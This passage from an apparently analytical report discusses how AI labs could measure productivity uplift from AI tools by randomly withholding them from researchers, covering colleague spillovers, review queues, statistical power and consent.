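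A lab could still use such a survey. Surveying people before the draw would show whether those who refuse or seek exemptions expect more from AI than those who stay. Repeating the survey after a month without AI would show whether the experience changes their answers, and comparing the answers with measured times would give the lab its own correction factor. METR advises companies to survey managers or productivity researchers too, since they may judge gains more accurately than the individuals themselves.

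The survey also asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model had estimated the salaries and partly because employees don't receive the full value of their own productivity. It suggests that a future survey remove some respondents' access for a month, with a known probability, so that the answers have consequences.

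Paying researchers to work without AI could also help with the bias from refusal. A lab could ask each researcher for the smallest payment they would accept for a month without AI, then draw a price at random between $0 and $10,000. If the price is at least what the researcher asked for, they receive it and lose AI for the month. Otherwise, they keep their tools. Economists use this procedure because it gives people no reason to misstate their figure. Someone who asks for $2,000 has an 80% chance of losing AI, and someone who asks for $9,000 has a 10% chance. When estimating how long work takes on average without AI, the lab can give the second person's results eight times the weight of the first person's, because people who ask for $9,000 are one-eighth as likely to lose their tools. People who ask for more than $10,000 never lose their tools, so the estimate does not cover them, but the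 lab would know how many there are. METR did not have a count of the developers who turned down its trial.

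## Contamination through colleagues who use AI

Even if everyone follows their assignment, a withholding program can give the wrong answer, because researchers who lose their AI tools still work with colleagues who have them. A simple randomized trial assumes that each person's result depends only on their own assignment, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption. It holds for a headache pill, since one patient's pill doesn't cure another patient's headache. It fails for vaccines, which also protect the people around the vaccinated, and in a lab, where researchers share code, reviewers and computing power.

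Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of work a month in a lab where nobody has AI and 2 units in a lab where everybody has it, so the true uplift for the group is 2. The lab where everybody has AI then takes it away from a few people. If those people still benefit from their colleagues' AI, for instance through better shared code, they might produce 1.3 units, and the lab would measure an uplift of 1.54 (2/1.3), which is too low. If they instead have to wait longer for reviews because their colleagues are submitting more code, they might produce only 0.8 units, and the lab would measure 2.5 (2/0.8), which is too high.

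When only a few people lose their tools, the output of everyone else hardly changes, so the error comes almost entirely from the people without AI. The true effect is then

effect on the whole group = measured uplift × spillover,

where the spillover is what a person without AI produces among AI users, divided by what they would produce if nobody had AI. In the example, 1.54 × 1.3 and 2.5 × 0.8 both give 2. The trial supplies the measured uplift but not the spillover. If all the lab knew was that the spillover lay between 0.8 and 1.3, a measured uplift of 2 could mean an effect on the whole group of anything from 1.6 to 2.6.

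### How AI help reaches people without AI

Much of the help that researchers without AI get from colleagues' AI tools comes through shared files. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company offered them the agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI. In an accompanying survey, one engineer described using the agents for "creating tools for our team and others to use". A colleague without AI who uses such a tool gets part of the benefit, and the rules for the withheld condition allow this.

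Colleagues can also use AI on behalf of a researcher who isn't allowed to use it. Even if the researcher is forbidden to ask for this, a teammate who hears about a bug at lunch may still have an agent fix it that afternoon. Reviewers can do the same without noticing. If a reviewer asks a chatbot what is wrong with the researcher's code and pastes the answer into the review, the author gets AI help without breaking any rule.

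Working among AI users may also make people more likely to break the rules. Ten developers in Microsoft's Copilot control group did so by adopting the tool early. In the later Microsoft study, engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI in a given week if their colleagues had been using it. Where more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, the odds were about three times as high as where none had. The odds were 54% higher when regular review partners had been using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that they cannot separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together. They also studied a tool that everyone was free to use, so their results are weak evidence of how people behave under a ban.

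Contamination is hardest to police when it spreads through ideas, because no log will show it. If a colleague's agents run forty experiments overnight and the colleague tells a researcher without AI that one approach failed, that researcher may save a week of work.

All of these channels help the person without AI, so they make the measured uplift too small. But colleagues' AI use can also create work for others. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a sprint in which twelve applied AI researchers at Microsoft formed three teams, each with 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using any of several AI tools. All three teams said that AI produced material faster than they could check it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but could record what the team did with the output for only six. One participant wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not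 team work". About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment.

Every team had AI, so there was no comparison group, and the deadline may explain much of what went wrong. Sankaran and Banerjee treat the session as a source of hypotheses. If the pattern holds in ordinary work, though, somebody has to read all that output, and a teammate without agents is an obvious candidate. Time spent checking other people's AI-written drafts would come out of that teammate's own research, and the lab would count the loss as a benefit of AI.

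### Queues for code review

The best evidence on queues comes from software companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 300 million events, such as code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted yet or never did. If pull requests rise by 30 a month at a firm that adopts agents and by 10 at the others, the estimated effect of the agents is 20. This staggered difference-in-differences design assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long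 security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm that expects a busy year might also hurry its approvals.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Firms completed only slightly more tasks, a difference that chance could explain, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled, and reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

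Pull requests rose by 23% and comments per pull request by 35%, so total review comments rose by about 66%. The share of staff who reviewed code rose by only 14%. AI agents wrote 23% of the comments, so the load on human reviewers probably still grew, but by less than these figures suggest.

The study compares whole firms, so it doesn't show how long a person without agents waits for code review when their colleagues use them. If reviews take longer only because AI-written code is harder to check, a reviewer might approve hand-written code as quickly as before. But if reviewers work through requests in order of arrival, hand-written code waits behind any AI-written code submitted earlier.

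In the second case, the distortion can be large. Suppose a task takes ten days by hand and five with AI, and then has to be reviewed. Suppose also that the wait for review is 7 days in a lab without AI and 10.5 days in a lab where most people use agents, which is close to the figures from the Jellyfish data.

| | Work | Wait for review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the lab has AI | 10 days | 7 days | 17 days |
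| Person without AI among AI users | 10 days | 10.5 days | 20.5 days |
| AI user | 5 days | 10.5 days | 15.5 days |

A lab that randomly withheld AI would compare the last two rows and find an uplift of 1.32 (20.5/15.5). But AI has cut the whole lab's time for this task only from 17 days to 15.5, a factor of 1.10. If the lab measured time only until a researcher submitted the code, it would find an uplift of 2, which is correct for the work itself but ignores the queue.

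This kind of contamination also distorts the trend that a standing program exists to measure. Chen and Stratton think much of the bottleneck could disappear if AI-written code improves and needs less checking, Infobae reports. If the wait fell back to 7 days, the program would miss most of the improvement, because the measured uplift would rise from 1.32 to 1.42 while the true effect on the lab would rise from 1.10 to 1.42.

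### Competition for computing power

Competition for computing power can produce a measured uplift even if AI doesn't increase the number of experiments the lab runs. Suppose ten researchers share a cluster that can run 100 experiments a month. Each would request ten without AI and twenty with it. If the lab takes AI away from one of them, the cluster receives 190 requests. If the lab picks requests at random, each AI user gets about 10.5 experiments and the person without AI gets about 5.3. The lab would report that AI doubles the number of experiments a researcher runs, but the cluster runs 100 a month with or without AI. AI users may choose better experiments, but counting experiments wouldn't show that.

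If the lab instead gave everyone a quota of ten experiments, the person without AI would also run ten, and the measured uplift would be 1, which is correct for this outcome. A withholding program should therefore fix each participant's share of computing power before the random draw. Fixing shares of reviewers' time is harder, because a reviewer assigned only to people without AI is no longer available to the others, which slows the comparison group.

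### What trials have found about spillovers

Dillon and colleagues looked for spillovers in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial. They split workers at the median share of close coworkers who had a licence, which was 11.9%. Being offered a licence saved 1.4 hours of email a week in the group above the median and 1.2 hours in the group below it. It also cut the time to complete documents edited by several people, which took about twelve days on average, by 54 hours in the group above the median and 18 hours in the group below it. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

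This is weak evidence that spillovers are small. Even in the group above the median, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had a licence, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect effects on teams. The number of licensed coworkers was also not random. The split shows only whether AI helps a worker more when colleagues have it too, so it doesn't measure whether colleagues' AI helps a worker without it.

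The trial also measured what AI adds for a few users in a company where hardly anyone has it, whereas a withholding program at a frontier lab measures what a few people lose when almost everyone else has it. In the example at the start of this section, someone without AI produces 1.3 among AI users. A lone AI user in a lab without AI might produce 1.8, because they couldn't use tools that colleagues had written with AI. The first kind of trial would then measure an uplift of 1.8 and the withholding program an uplift of 1.54, both below the effect of 2 on the whole group.

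Studies without random assignment have the same problem. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted agents merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. They predicted that baseline from engineers at the same company who never used the agents, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If the adopters' extra code slowed down reviews for everyone, that slowdown would cancel out too, and the 24% would overstate the gain to the company. They also ran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%). This check is reassuring about other differences between the groups, but it can't detect spillovers, which would begin only when people had the tools.

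### Assigning whole teams

Paskov and colleagues write that other fields have encountered interference before, but that the standard remedies are inadequate for trials of language models. The most obvious remedy is to withhold AI from whole teams. This makes the estimates less precise, but it means that nobody assigned to work without AI has a teammate with an agent.

Some trials have already randomized small teams, including Procter & Gamble's, which used pairs of employees. According to its public registration, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* randomizes both individual freelancers and pairs, has them produce a real deliverable on a purpose-built platform, and logs all their communication and AI use. These pairs have little contact with one another. But teams at a lab share a codebase and a computing cluster, and often review one another's code, so randomizing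 by team prevents contamination only within teams.

A lab can reduce the remaining contamination by grouping researchers according to records of who works together rather than the organisation chart. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, for example, counted two engineers as review partners if they had exchanged at least three reviews in thirteen weeks. A lab could use the same kind of data to form groups that do most of their reviewing internally.

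### Varying the share withheld across teams

Assigning whole teams avoids some contamination but doesn't measure it. To measure it, a lab can randomly choose what share of each team will lose AI, then randomly choose which team members will lose it. The statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran analysed this design in 2008 for infectious diseases, where a vaccine's effect on one person depends on how many others have had it.

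Suppose three teams of ten do similar work, and the first draw sets the number of people who lose AI at two on one team, six on another and all ten on the third. The outputs below are invented.

| Team | People without AI | Output per AI user | Output per person without AI | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.86 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 1.9 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| C | 10 of 10 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |

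Comparing people with and without AI inside Team A gives an uplift of 1.54 (2.0/1.3), the effect of a person's own access when most of their colleagues have AI. The same comparison inside Team B gives 1.65, the effect when fewer colleagues have it. Comparing the people without AI in Team A with those in Team C gives 1.3, the effect of colleagues' AI on somebody who has none. Comparing the AI users in Team A with Team C gives 2.0, the combined effect. A program that only had teams like Team A could have measured the 1.54 but none of the other effects.

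A real trial would need many teams at each level, because with only one, a difference between teams could easily come from their projects. It would also need some teams with no AI at all. A lab unwilling to include those could extrapolate from teams like A and B. In the table, output without AI falls by 0.15 as the share of people without AI rises from 20% to 60%, so a straight line correctly predicts 1.0 at 100%. But suppose the benefit comes from tools that one teammate with agents could build for everybody. People without AI would then produce 1.3 in both teams, the line would predict 1.3 at 100%, and the lab would again conclude that AI has an effect of about 1.54.

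The design also assumes that teams don't affect one another. Team C still uses code that other teams wrote with AI and waits behind their requests for review and computing power, so its output of 1.0 is not quite what it would produce if nobody in the lab had AI.

The scheme for 200 researchers could include a simple version of this. In some four-week blocks, chosen at random, the computer would scatter the 20 people without AI across the teams. In the others, it would pick two whole teams of ten. The lab would withhold AI for no more research time than before. A lasting gap between the effects measured in the two kinds of block would show the size of the spillover inside teams, though measuring it well would probably take years.

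### Estimating each person's exposure

Another approach is to record how much AI surrounds each person and estimate its effect directly. A simple model is

log(output) = α + β × AI + γ × E + error,

where AI is 1 for people who have the tools and 0 for those who do not, and E is the share of a person's regular collaborators who have them. The effect of a person's own access is e^β, and the effect of everybody having AI is e^(β+γ). In the example where colleagues' AI raises a person's output from 1 to 1.3, β is 0.43 and γ is 0.26. They add up to 0.69, and e^0.69 is 2.

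Fitting the model requires people with very different values of E, but a small program has few of them. If the lab withholds AI from 10% of staff and everyone has ten collaborators, about 35% of people will have ten collaborators with AI, 39% will have nine and 19% will have eight. So E is between 80% and 100% for 93% of people, and the lab has to extrapolate from there to zero. E will vary more among people with only two collaborators, but they probably do more solitary work, so the lab should compare them only with each other.

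It also matters which colleagues the model counts as collaborators. In the Microsoft data, a person's first use of the tool was much more strongly associated with use by people in the same wider reporting group than with use by review partners, so a model that included only one of these groups could miss much of the effect. E cannot capture a channel that reaches everyone equally, such as a lab-wide queue for computing power.

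*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring compliance, and logs of AI use can also help trace contamination. A lab can count how often people in the withheld condition run code that an agent wrote after randomization, or how often a colleague's agent edits their files. These counts measure how much help reached them, but not how much slower they would have been without it. Searching messages for signs of AI help from colleagues would reveal more, but staff might object, and it would still miss what colleagues tell each other in person.

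### Which effect a lab or regulator needs

For a manager deciding how many people should have agents, the useful comparison is between team averages, such as 1.86 and 1.45 in the table. An individual's uplift can mislead because it includes the work an AI user gains but not the time colleagues lose in a longer queue.

A regulator, or a lab checking a threshold like Anthropic's, needs to know the effect of everybody having AI compared with nobody having it. An experiment that leaves AI running in the rest of the lab can measure this only with assumptions about spillovers. A switchback experiment, which would switch AI on or off at random for the whole lab in each period, would remove the interference between colleagues but not the carryover between periods. Randomizing monthly for a year would give only twelve draws, and nobody would have AI in about half of those months, which no lab is likely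 to accept. The closest practical substitute for the whole lab is a research division with its own codebase, reviewers and computing budget, though the result would apply only to that division.

Cotra's calculation needs a slightly different measure of uplift, with computing power held fixed, because it accounts for computing power separately. If people without AI lose machine time to colleagues with agents, the measured uplift includes part of the effect of computing power, and the calculation counts that part twice. Equal quotas of machine time avoid this double counting.

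The remaining uncertainty about spillover matters most when the result is close to the lab's threshold, a doubling of its speed. By the earlier calculation from Cotra's assumptions, a measured uplift of 4 means that the lab moves 1.5 times as fast. If the spillover is anywhere between 0.8 and 1.3, the lab moves 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, well short of a doubling. For a measured uplift of 7, the same range of spillover gives about 1.7 to 2.0, so the lab could not tell whether it had reached its threshold without knowing how much its AI users help or hinder colleagues who have no AI.

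## How much withholding is needed for a usable estimate

How much work a lab must do without AI depends on what it wants to find out. A few dozen tasks are enough to show that AI nearly doubles people's speed. Showing that the speed-up has grown by a fifth since last quarter takes hundreds of tasks in each quarter.

### Standard error and power

The standard error measures how much an estimate varies from one random draw to the next. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

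Uplift is a ratio, so it is easiest to work with the logarithm of task time. An uplift of 2 lowers the log of a task's time by 0.69 whether the task takes an hour or a month. The lab subtracts the average log time with AI from the average log time without it, and the standard error of that difference is

standard error = σ / √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share of tasks from which the lab withholds AI, and σ is the standard deviation of log task times within each condition, after adjusting for anything the lab knew about each task beforehand. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the lab withholds AI from half the tasks, and falls to 0.09 when it withholds AI from a tenth.

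*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines power as the probability that an experiment detects a specified effect when that effect is present. Researchers usually aim for 80% and count an effect as detected when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which is a two-sided test at the 5% level. The estimate must then lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For it to do so four times in five, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

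minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

A trial will often miss a smaller effect than this, so "no significant difference" from a small trial says little.

### A working figure from METR's 2025 trial

No frontier lab has published the spread of its researchers' task times. The best public substitute comes from METR's first trial with open-source programmers. Becker and colleagues estimated that AI lengthened tasks by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The spread in that trial can be calculated from this interval.

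1. On the log scale the interval runs from log 1.02 = 0.020 to log 1.39 = 0.329, so it is 0.309 wide.
2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is 0.309 / 3.92, or about 0.08.
3. Of the 246 tasks, developers did 110 without AI, so √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(246 × 0.447 × 0.553) = 7.8.
4. The spread σ is 0.079 × 7.8, or about 0.62.

If log times follow a bell curve, a spread of 0.62 means about two-thirds of tasks took between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the typical task with the same forecast and AI access.

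Now suppose that uplift is 1.8 in one quarter and 2.2 in the next. On the log scale the rise is log(2.2/1.8) = 0.20. Both quarterly estimates contain error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of one quarter. To detect the rise, the lab needs

0.20 = 2.8 × √2 × 0.62 / √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)),

which gives *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) ≈ 150. If the lab withholds AI from half the tasks, it needs 150 / 0.25, or about 600 tasks in each quarter. If it withholds AI from a tenth, it needs 150 / 0.09, or about 1,660, of which about 166 are done without AI. The table gives the same calculation for other questions.

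| What the trial should show | Tasks needed, half withheld | Tasks needed, a tenth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift is 1.8, not 1 | 35 | 97 (10 without AI) |
| Uplift has doubled since last quarter | 50 per quarter | 140 per quarter (14 without AI) |
| Uplift has risen from 1.8 to 2.2 | 600 per quarter | 1,660 per quarter (166 without AI) |
| Uplift has risen from 1.8 to 2.0 | 2,200 per quarter | 6,000 per quarter (600 without AI) |

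Large uplifts and sudden jumps are easy to detect. If the doubling that Anthropic's staff reported within a few months was real, a modest program would have detected it. Gradual change, which a standing program is supposed to track, is much harder to detect.

The scheme for 200 researchers described earlier would produce about 65 AI-free person-blocks a quarter and 520 with AI. If the times for these blocks vary as much as METR's task times, the standard error is about 0.08 per quarter, and a measured uplift of 2 would have an interval from 1.7 to 2.35. From an uplift of 1.8, the smallest rise the scheme could reliably detect is to 2.5 between consecutive quarters, or to 2.1 between consecutive full years.

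A standard error of 0.08 is small enough to assess uplift against Anthropic's threshold. At a measured uplift of 4, the interval would be 3.4 to 4.7. On Cotra's assumptions, with algorithms accounting for half of past progress, the whole lab would then be moving 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Uncertainty about spillover between colleagues produces a range of about the same width, so a larger trial would improve the answer only a little.

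### Why the real numbers are larger

The formula treats each task as separate evidence, but tasks from one person resemble each other. A lab learns less about its staff from three tasks by a researcher who is unusually good with agents than from one task by each of three researchers. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling developers and then tasks within each developer, their interval became somewhat wider. With only 16 developers, they could say much more about those 16 than about programmers in general.

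METR's follow-up trial also suggests a larger spread. Combining its two intervals gives a σ of about 0.8, assuming that all 800 or so tasks counted and half were done with AI. A σ that large would raise the requirement from 600 tasks a quarter to about 1,000. The follow-up covered a wider range of projects and had less reliable time records, both of which may have added noise.

The two METR trials show how imprecise a measured change can be. Among the developers who took part in both, uplift was 1.45 times as high in the follow-up as the whole group's had been in early 2025. If the trials are treated as independent, the interval around that ratio runs from about 1.05 to 2.0, so uplift may have barely risen or may have doubled. This interval doesn't account for the people and tasks that stayed out of the follow-up. Estimates for shorter periods are even less precise. When Becker and colleagues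 split their results by the month in which work began, the intervals for January and May reached roughly 1,800%.

### Why research is harder to measure than programming

Becker and colleagues asked developers to split up any task longer than about two hours. At two hours each, 600 tasks would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of one person's work. Research tasks that end in a result usually take longer. If they took ten working days each, 600 would occupy 92 researchers for a quarter, and 1,660 would occupy 255.

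Few labs have that many people doing one kind of work. Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview in March 2026 covered 130 employees, according to The Decoder. If a program had 130 participants who each finished three tasks a quarter, and withheld AI from a tenth of those tasks, the smallest change it could reliably detect would be a rise from 1.8 to 2.7.

Uplift is harder to estimate for senior researchers because there are few of them and their decisions affect everyone else's work. If a lab has 20 senior researchers and two work without AI in each four-week block, a measured uplift of 2 for this group would have an interval from about 1.6 to 2.6 after a year. The lab could not tell whether AI helps its senior staff more or less than its junior staff unless the difference were very large.

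A few projects may also supply most of a lab's progress. Suppose one project in twenty is worth 100 units and the rest are worth 1 each. The average is about 6 and the standard deviation is about 22, or 3.6 times the average. If the lab compares the average value of projects with and without AI, this ratio replaces σ in the formula. Showing that AI raises average value by a factor of 1.8 then takes about 1,200 projects instead of 35, and showing that the factor has risen from 1.8 to 2.2 takes about 20,000 per quarter instead of 600. More projects are needed because the average depends heavily on how many big projects each group happens to get. A group of 166 projects without AI would include about eight big ones, but chance would typically move that number up or down by three, which shifts the average by about a third.

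The time to reach a result specified in advance varies much less, which is another reason to make it the main outcome. But an average of log times gives a breakthrough the same weight as a routine chore, which matters if AI helps most with work of little value. Kwa considers the possibility that AI speeds up some low-stakes code more than twentyfold, although that code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. A lab can have a rater estimate each task's importance before the draw, then report the uplift for important tasks separately. The intervals will be wider because each category has fewer tasks.

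Some outcomes also arrive late. A lab may not know whether a new training method works until it trains its next large model, perhaps six months later. By then the researchers who went without AI have changed projects, and the AI tools being tested are out of date. An intermediate milestone, such as a positive result on a small model, arrives sooner but is a less certain sign of value.

When few participants succeed, a small trial can reliably detect only a large relative increase in the success rate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a biology laboratory for eight weeks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. *The Paradox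 of Robustness* (2026) gives the minimum detectable difference for a yes-or-no outcome as 2.8 × √(2*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the average success rate and *n* is the number of people in each group. By this formula, language models would have had to raise the success rate from about 7% to about 23% for a trial of this size to detect the difference reliably.

### Lewis and Rao on advertising

Companies with far more data than any AI lab have run into the same problem. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 randomized trials of online advertising by large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median campaign reached more than a million people. The firms could link each person's ad exposure to their purchases, and the analysis adjusted for past purchases where possible.

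In a typical retail campaign, people spent $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn the advertiser a 25% return, the campaign had to raise spending by 35 cents a person. A trial with 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect of such a campaign 74% of the time. The median campaign would have had to be nine times larger to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return, the median retail trial would have needed 61 times as many people, and the median trial for the financial firms, where a person either opens an account or brings in nothing, would have needed 1,241 times as many. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval on the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

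A lab can measure uplift with dozens of tasks, while an advertiser needs millions of people, because AI tools should have a far larger effect than an advertisement. The lab loses this advantage if it tries to measure the value of research and that value varies as much relative to its average as consumer spending does. If the standard deviation were ten times the average, a lab would need about 6,500 projects to show that AI had doubled their average value.

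Lewis and Rao also warn against replacing noisy trials with ordinary records. If an advertiser shows its advertisements to people who are already 10% more likely to buy, the bias can be 600 times as large as the true effect. This kind of bias is less serious for estimates of the level of uplift, where the true effect is large, than for estimates of changes in uplift. A small shift in which tasks people choose to do with AI could easily look like a 20% rise in uplift.

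### The cost of assigning whole teams

Assigning whole teams reduces contamination, but it makes tasks from the same team share one condition. If a team has a difficult project, all its tasks are slow for the same reason. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of tasks per team and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between teams. The lab multiplies the number of tasks it needs by this figure.

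A lab with 25 teams of eight people, each person finishing three tasks a quarter, would produce 600 tasks, or 24 per team. If ρ is 0.1 (an invented figure), the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3, so the 600 tasks give about as much information as 180 independent ones. To detect a rise from 1.8 to 2.2 while withholding AI tools from half the teams, the lab would need nearly 2,000 tasks a quarter from about 80 teams. Collecting more tasks from the same teams would help little, because with this ρ one team can never supply more information than ten independent tasks.

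Having few teams also makes it harder to estimate how much teams differ from one another. With three teams in each condition, the multiplier of 2.8 in the formula rises to about 3.7, so the minimum detectable effect is a third larger. If the lab withheld AI from a tenth of 25 teams, it would have only two or three teams without AI. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only 12 teams to compare, so the standard formulas would have substantially overstated its power. It instead estimates power by simulating the experiment many times and running the planned analysis on each simulated result. A lab that assigns teams should do the same before it starts.

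*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated software teams that adopt AI at different times over thirteen four-week blocks. Twelve teams were enough to detect an effect on how often teams release software, with power of at least 98%. Detecting a change of about four percentage points in the share of releases that cause a failure took about 48 teams. Testing whether that effect differed between more and less capable teams took 384 teams for 91% power, and 192 teams gave only 61%. These conditions were favourable, since the simulation had no measurement error and nearly a third of the teams never adopted AI. Testing whether uplift differs between safety and capabilities teams is the same kind of comparison, and no lab has hundreds of each.

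### Getting more from the same amount of withholding

Comparing each researcher's work with and without AI can reduce the number of researchers needed. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI system that helps people change their habits, calculated that detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) would take at least 128 participants if different people were in the two groups, but only 34 if each person was measured under both conditions. These figures are comparable only if a person's two results have a correlation of about 0.5, and the reduction is smaller for people whose results vary a lot from month to month. A program that withholds AI from each researcher about once a year compares one AI-free block with many blocks with AI. This removes differences in ability between researchers, but an unusually good or bad month without AI can still distort a researcher's comparison.

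Adjusting for something the lab knew beforehand, such as a forecast, reduces noise. If it has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, it lowers the number of tasks needed by a share of about *r*². Developers' forecasts in METR's first trial had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they probably reduced the number of tasks needed by about a third. The spread of 0.62 already includes this reduction, so a lab that did not collect forecasts would need about 930 tasks a quarter instead of 600. Becker and colleagues found that who did each task explained little once they had adjusted for the forecasts, so a lab with good forecasts would probably gain little more by adjusting for past output. Past output is more useful when nobody can forecast the result, as with the total value of a month's work.

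Measuring each piece of work more precisely also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case where sampling more answers to each test question reduced the minimum detectable difference between AI models from 13.2% to 7.5%, without adding any questions. A lab could similarly have several raters score the same piece of work, or record the steps on the way to a result. Hong and colleagues analyzed such steps after finding so few completions. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned one. A lab can avoid that weakness by listing the steps in advance.

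A lab can also fit a straight line to four quarterly estimates on the log scale, instead of comparing two adjacent quarters. If uplift rises by 22% every quarter, this needs only a tenth as many tasks per quarter, about 60 if AI is withheld from half of them or 166 if it is withheld from a tenth. With this method, the scheme for 200 researchers could detect steady growth of about 11% a quarter. But the lab has to wait a year for the answer, and the line assumes steady growth. If uplift stayed flat for three quarters and then jumped when a new model arrived, the line would show the jump as gradual growth over the whole year.

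Several labs could pool their estimates, weighting each by its precision, and would need to share only the estimate and its standard error. If three labs each had a standard error of 0.08, the pooled standard error would be about 0.05. At an uplift of 2, the interval would narrow from 1.7–2.35 to about 1.8–2.2. The pooled estimate would be an average across labs with different tools, and it would be meaningful only if the labs withheld the same kinds of tools in the same way.

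Finally, a lab can report the probability that uplift rose or fell instead of testing whether each change is statistically significant. Suppose the scheme for 200 researchers measures an uplift of 1.8 in one quarter and 2.2 in the next. The usual test would not find this change significant (*p* = 0.08). A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible change and updates it with the data. The probability that uplift rose is 96% if the lab begins with no view about the size or direction of the change, and 87% if it begins by expecting most quarterly changes to be within 10% either way. The lab should state its starting assumption before it sees the data, because with so little evidence the assumption affects the answer. Estimates from small amounts of data can still be very uncertain under this method. *Echoes of AI* used Bayesian models and acknowledged its limited power, and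 one of its estimated effects on how productive developers felt had an interval from −2.46 to +2.31 standard deviations.

Whichever method it uses, a lab should publish every quarter's estimate, including those that are not statistically significant. Lewis and Rao note that a small trial that finds a significant effect usually overstates its size. If the true uplift rose from 1.8 to 2.0, or 11%, the rise would be significant under the scheme for 200 researchers only if it was measured as at least 25%. A lab that published only significant results would therefore report more than twice the true growth.

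## Consent and the ethics of withholding a tool believed to help

Lab managers routinely choose employees' tools without asking for formal consent, as when the company changes its code editor. But when a lab takes a tool it believes is good away from randomly chosen employees in order to learn something, its employees also become research subjects.

### Consent at work

People can't consent to a trial unless they know what it involves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends telling participants what data a trial collects and whether it logs their activity, checking that they understand, and asking for separate consent to each use of the data. Staff in a withholding program also need to know which tools are banned, the reason for the trial and their odds of selection. The lab hides the schedule to stop people from postponing work, so staff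 consent to a chance of losing the tools without knowing when.

In the scheme for 200 researchers, each eligible person has a one-in-nine chance of losing AI tools in any four-week block. Over a year of thirteen blocks, about 22% of people would keep their tools throughout, 39% would lose them once, and 39% would lose them at least twice. The average of 1.3 blocks a year sounds milder, so the lab should give staff both the average and this breakdown.

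Employees may find it hard to refuse a manager. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, calls for somebody outside the relationship to ask for consent when a potential participant depends on the researcher. In a lab, that means somebody outside the employee's chain of managers, who keeps the answers private.

Low odds of selection help hide refusals. If 20 of the 200 researchers refuse and the lab still draws 20 people per block from the other 180, about 32 of those 180 would go a whole year without losing their tools. A manager could not tell whether someone who had never lost access had refused or had never been selected. Colleagues would notice anyone who left partway through a block, so the lab should let people leave without asking for a reason. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends exit interviews, but an employee may hear an employer's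 questions as a demand for an excuse, so the interviews should be optional and an outsider should conduct them.

A lab could prevent refusals by making participation part of the job, which would avoid the bias that METR faced when developers declined to work without AI. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987) discussed a similar idea in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, that medical trials might need an ethics that justified conscripting their subjects. He answered that conscription might allow trials to continue but would hardly justify them.

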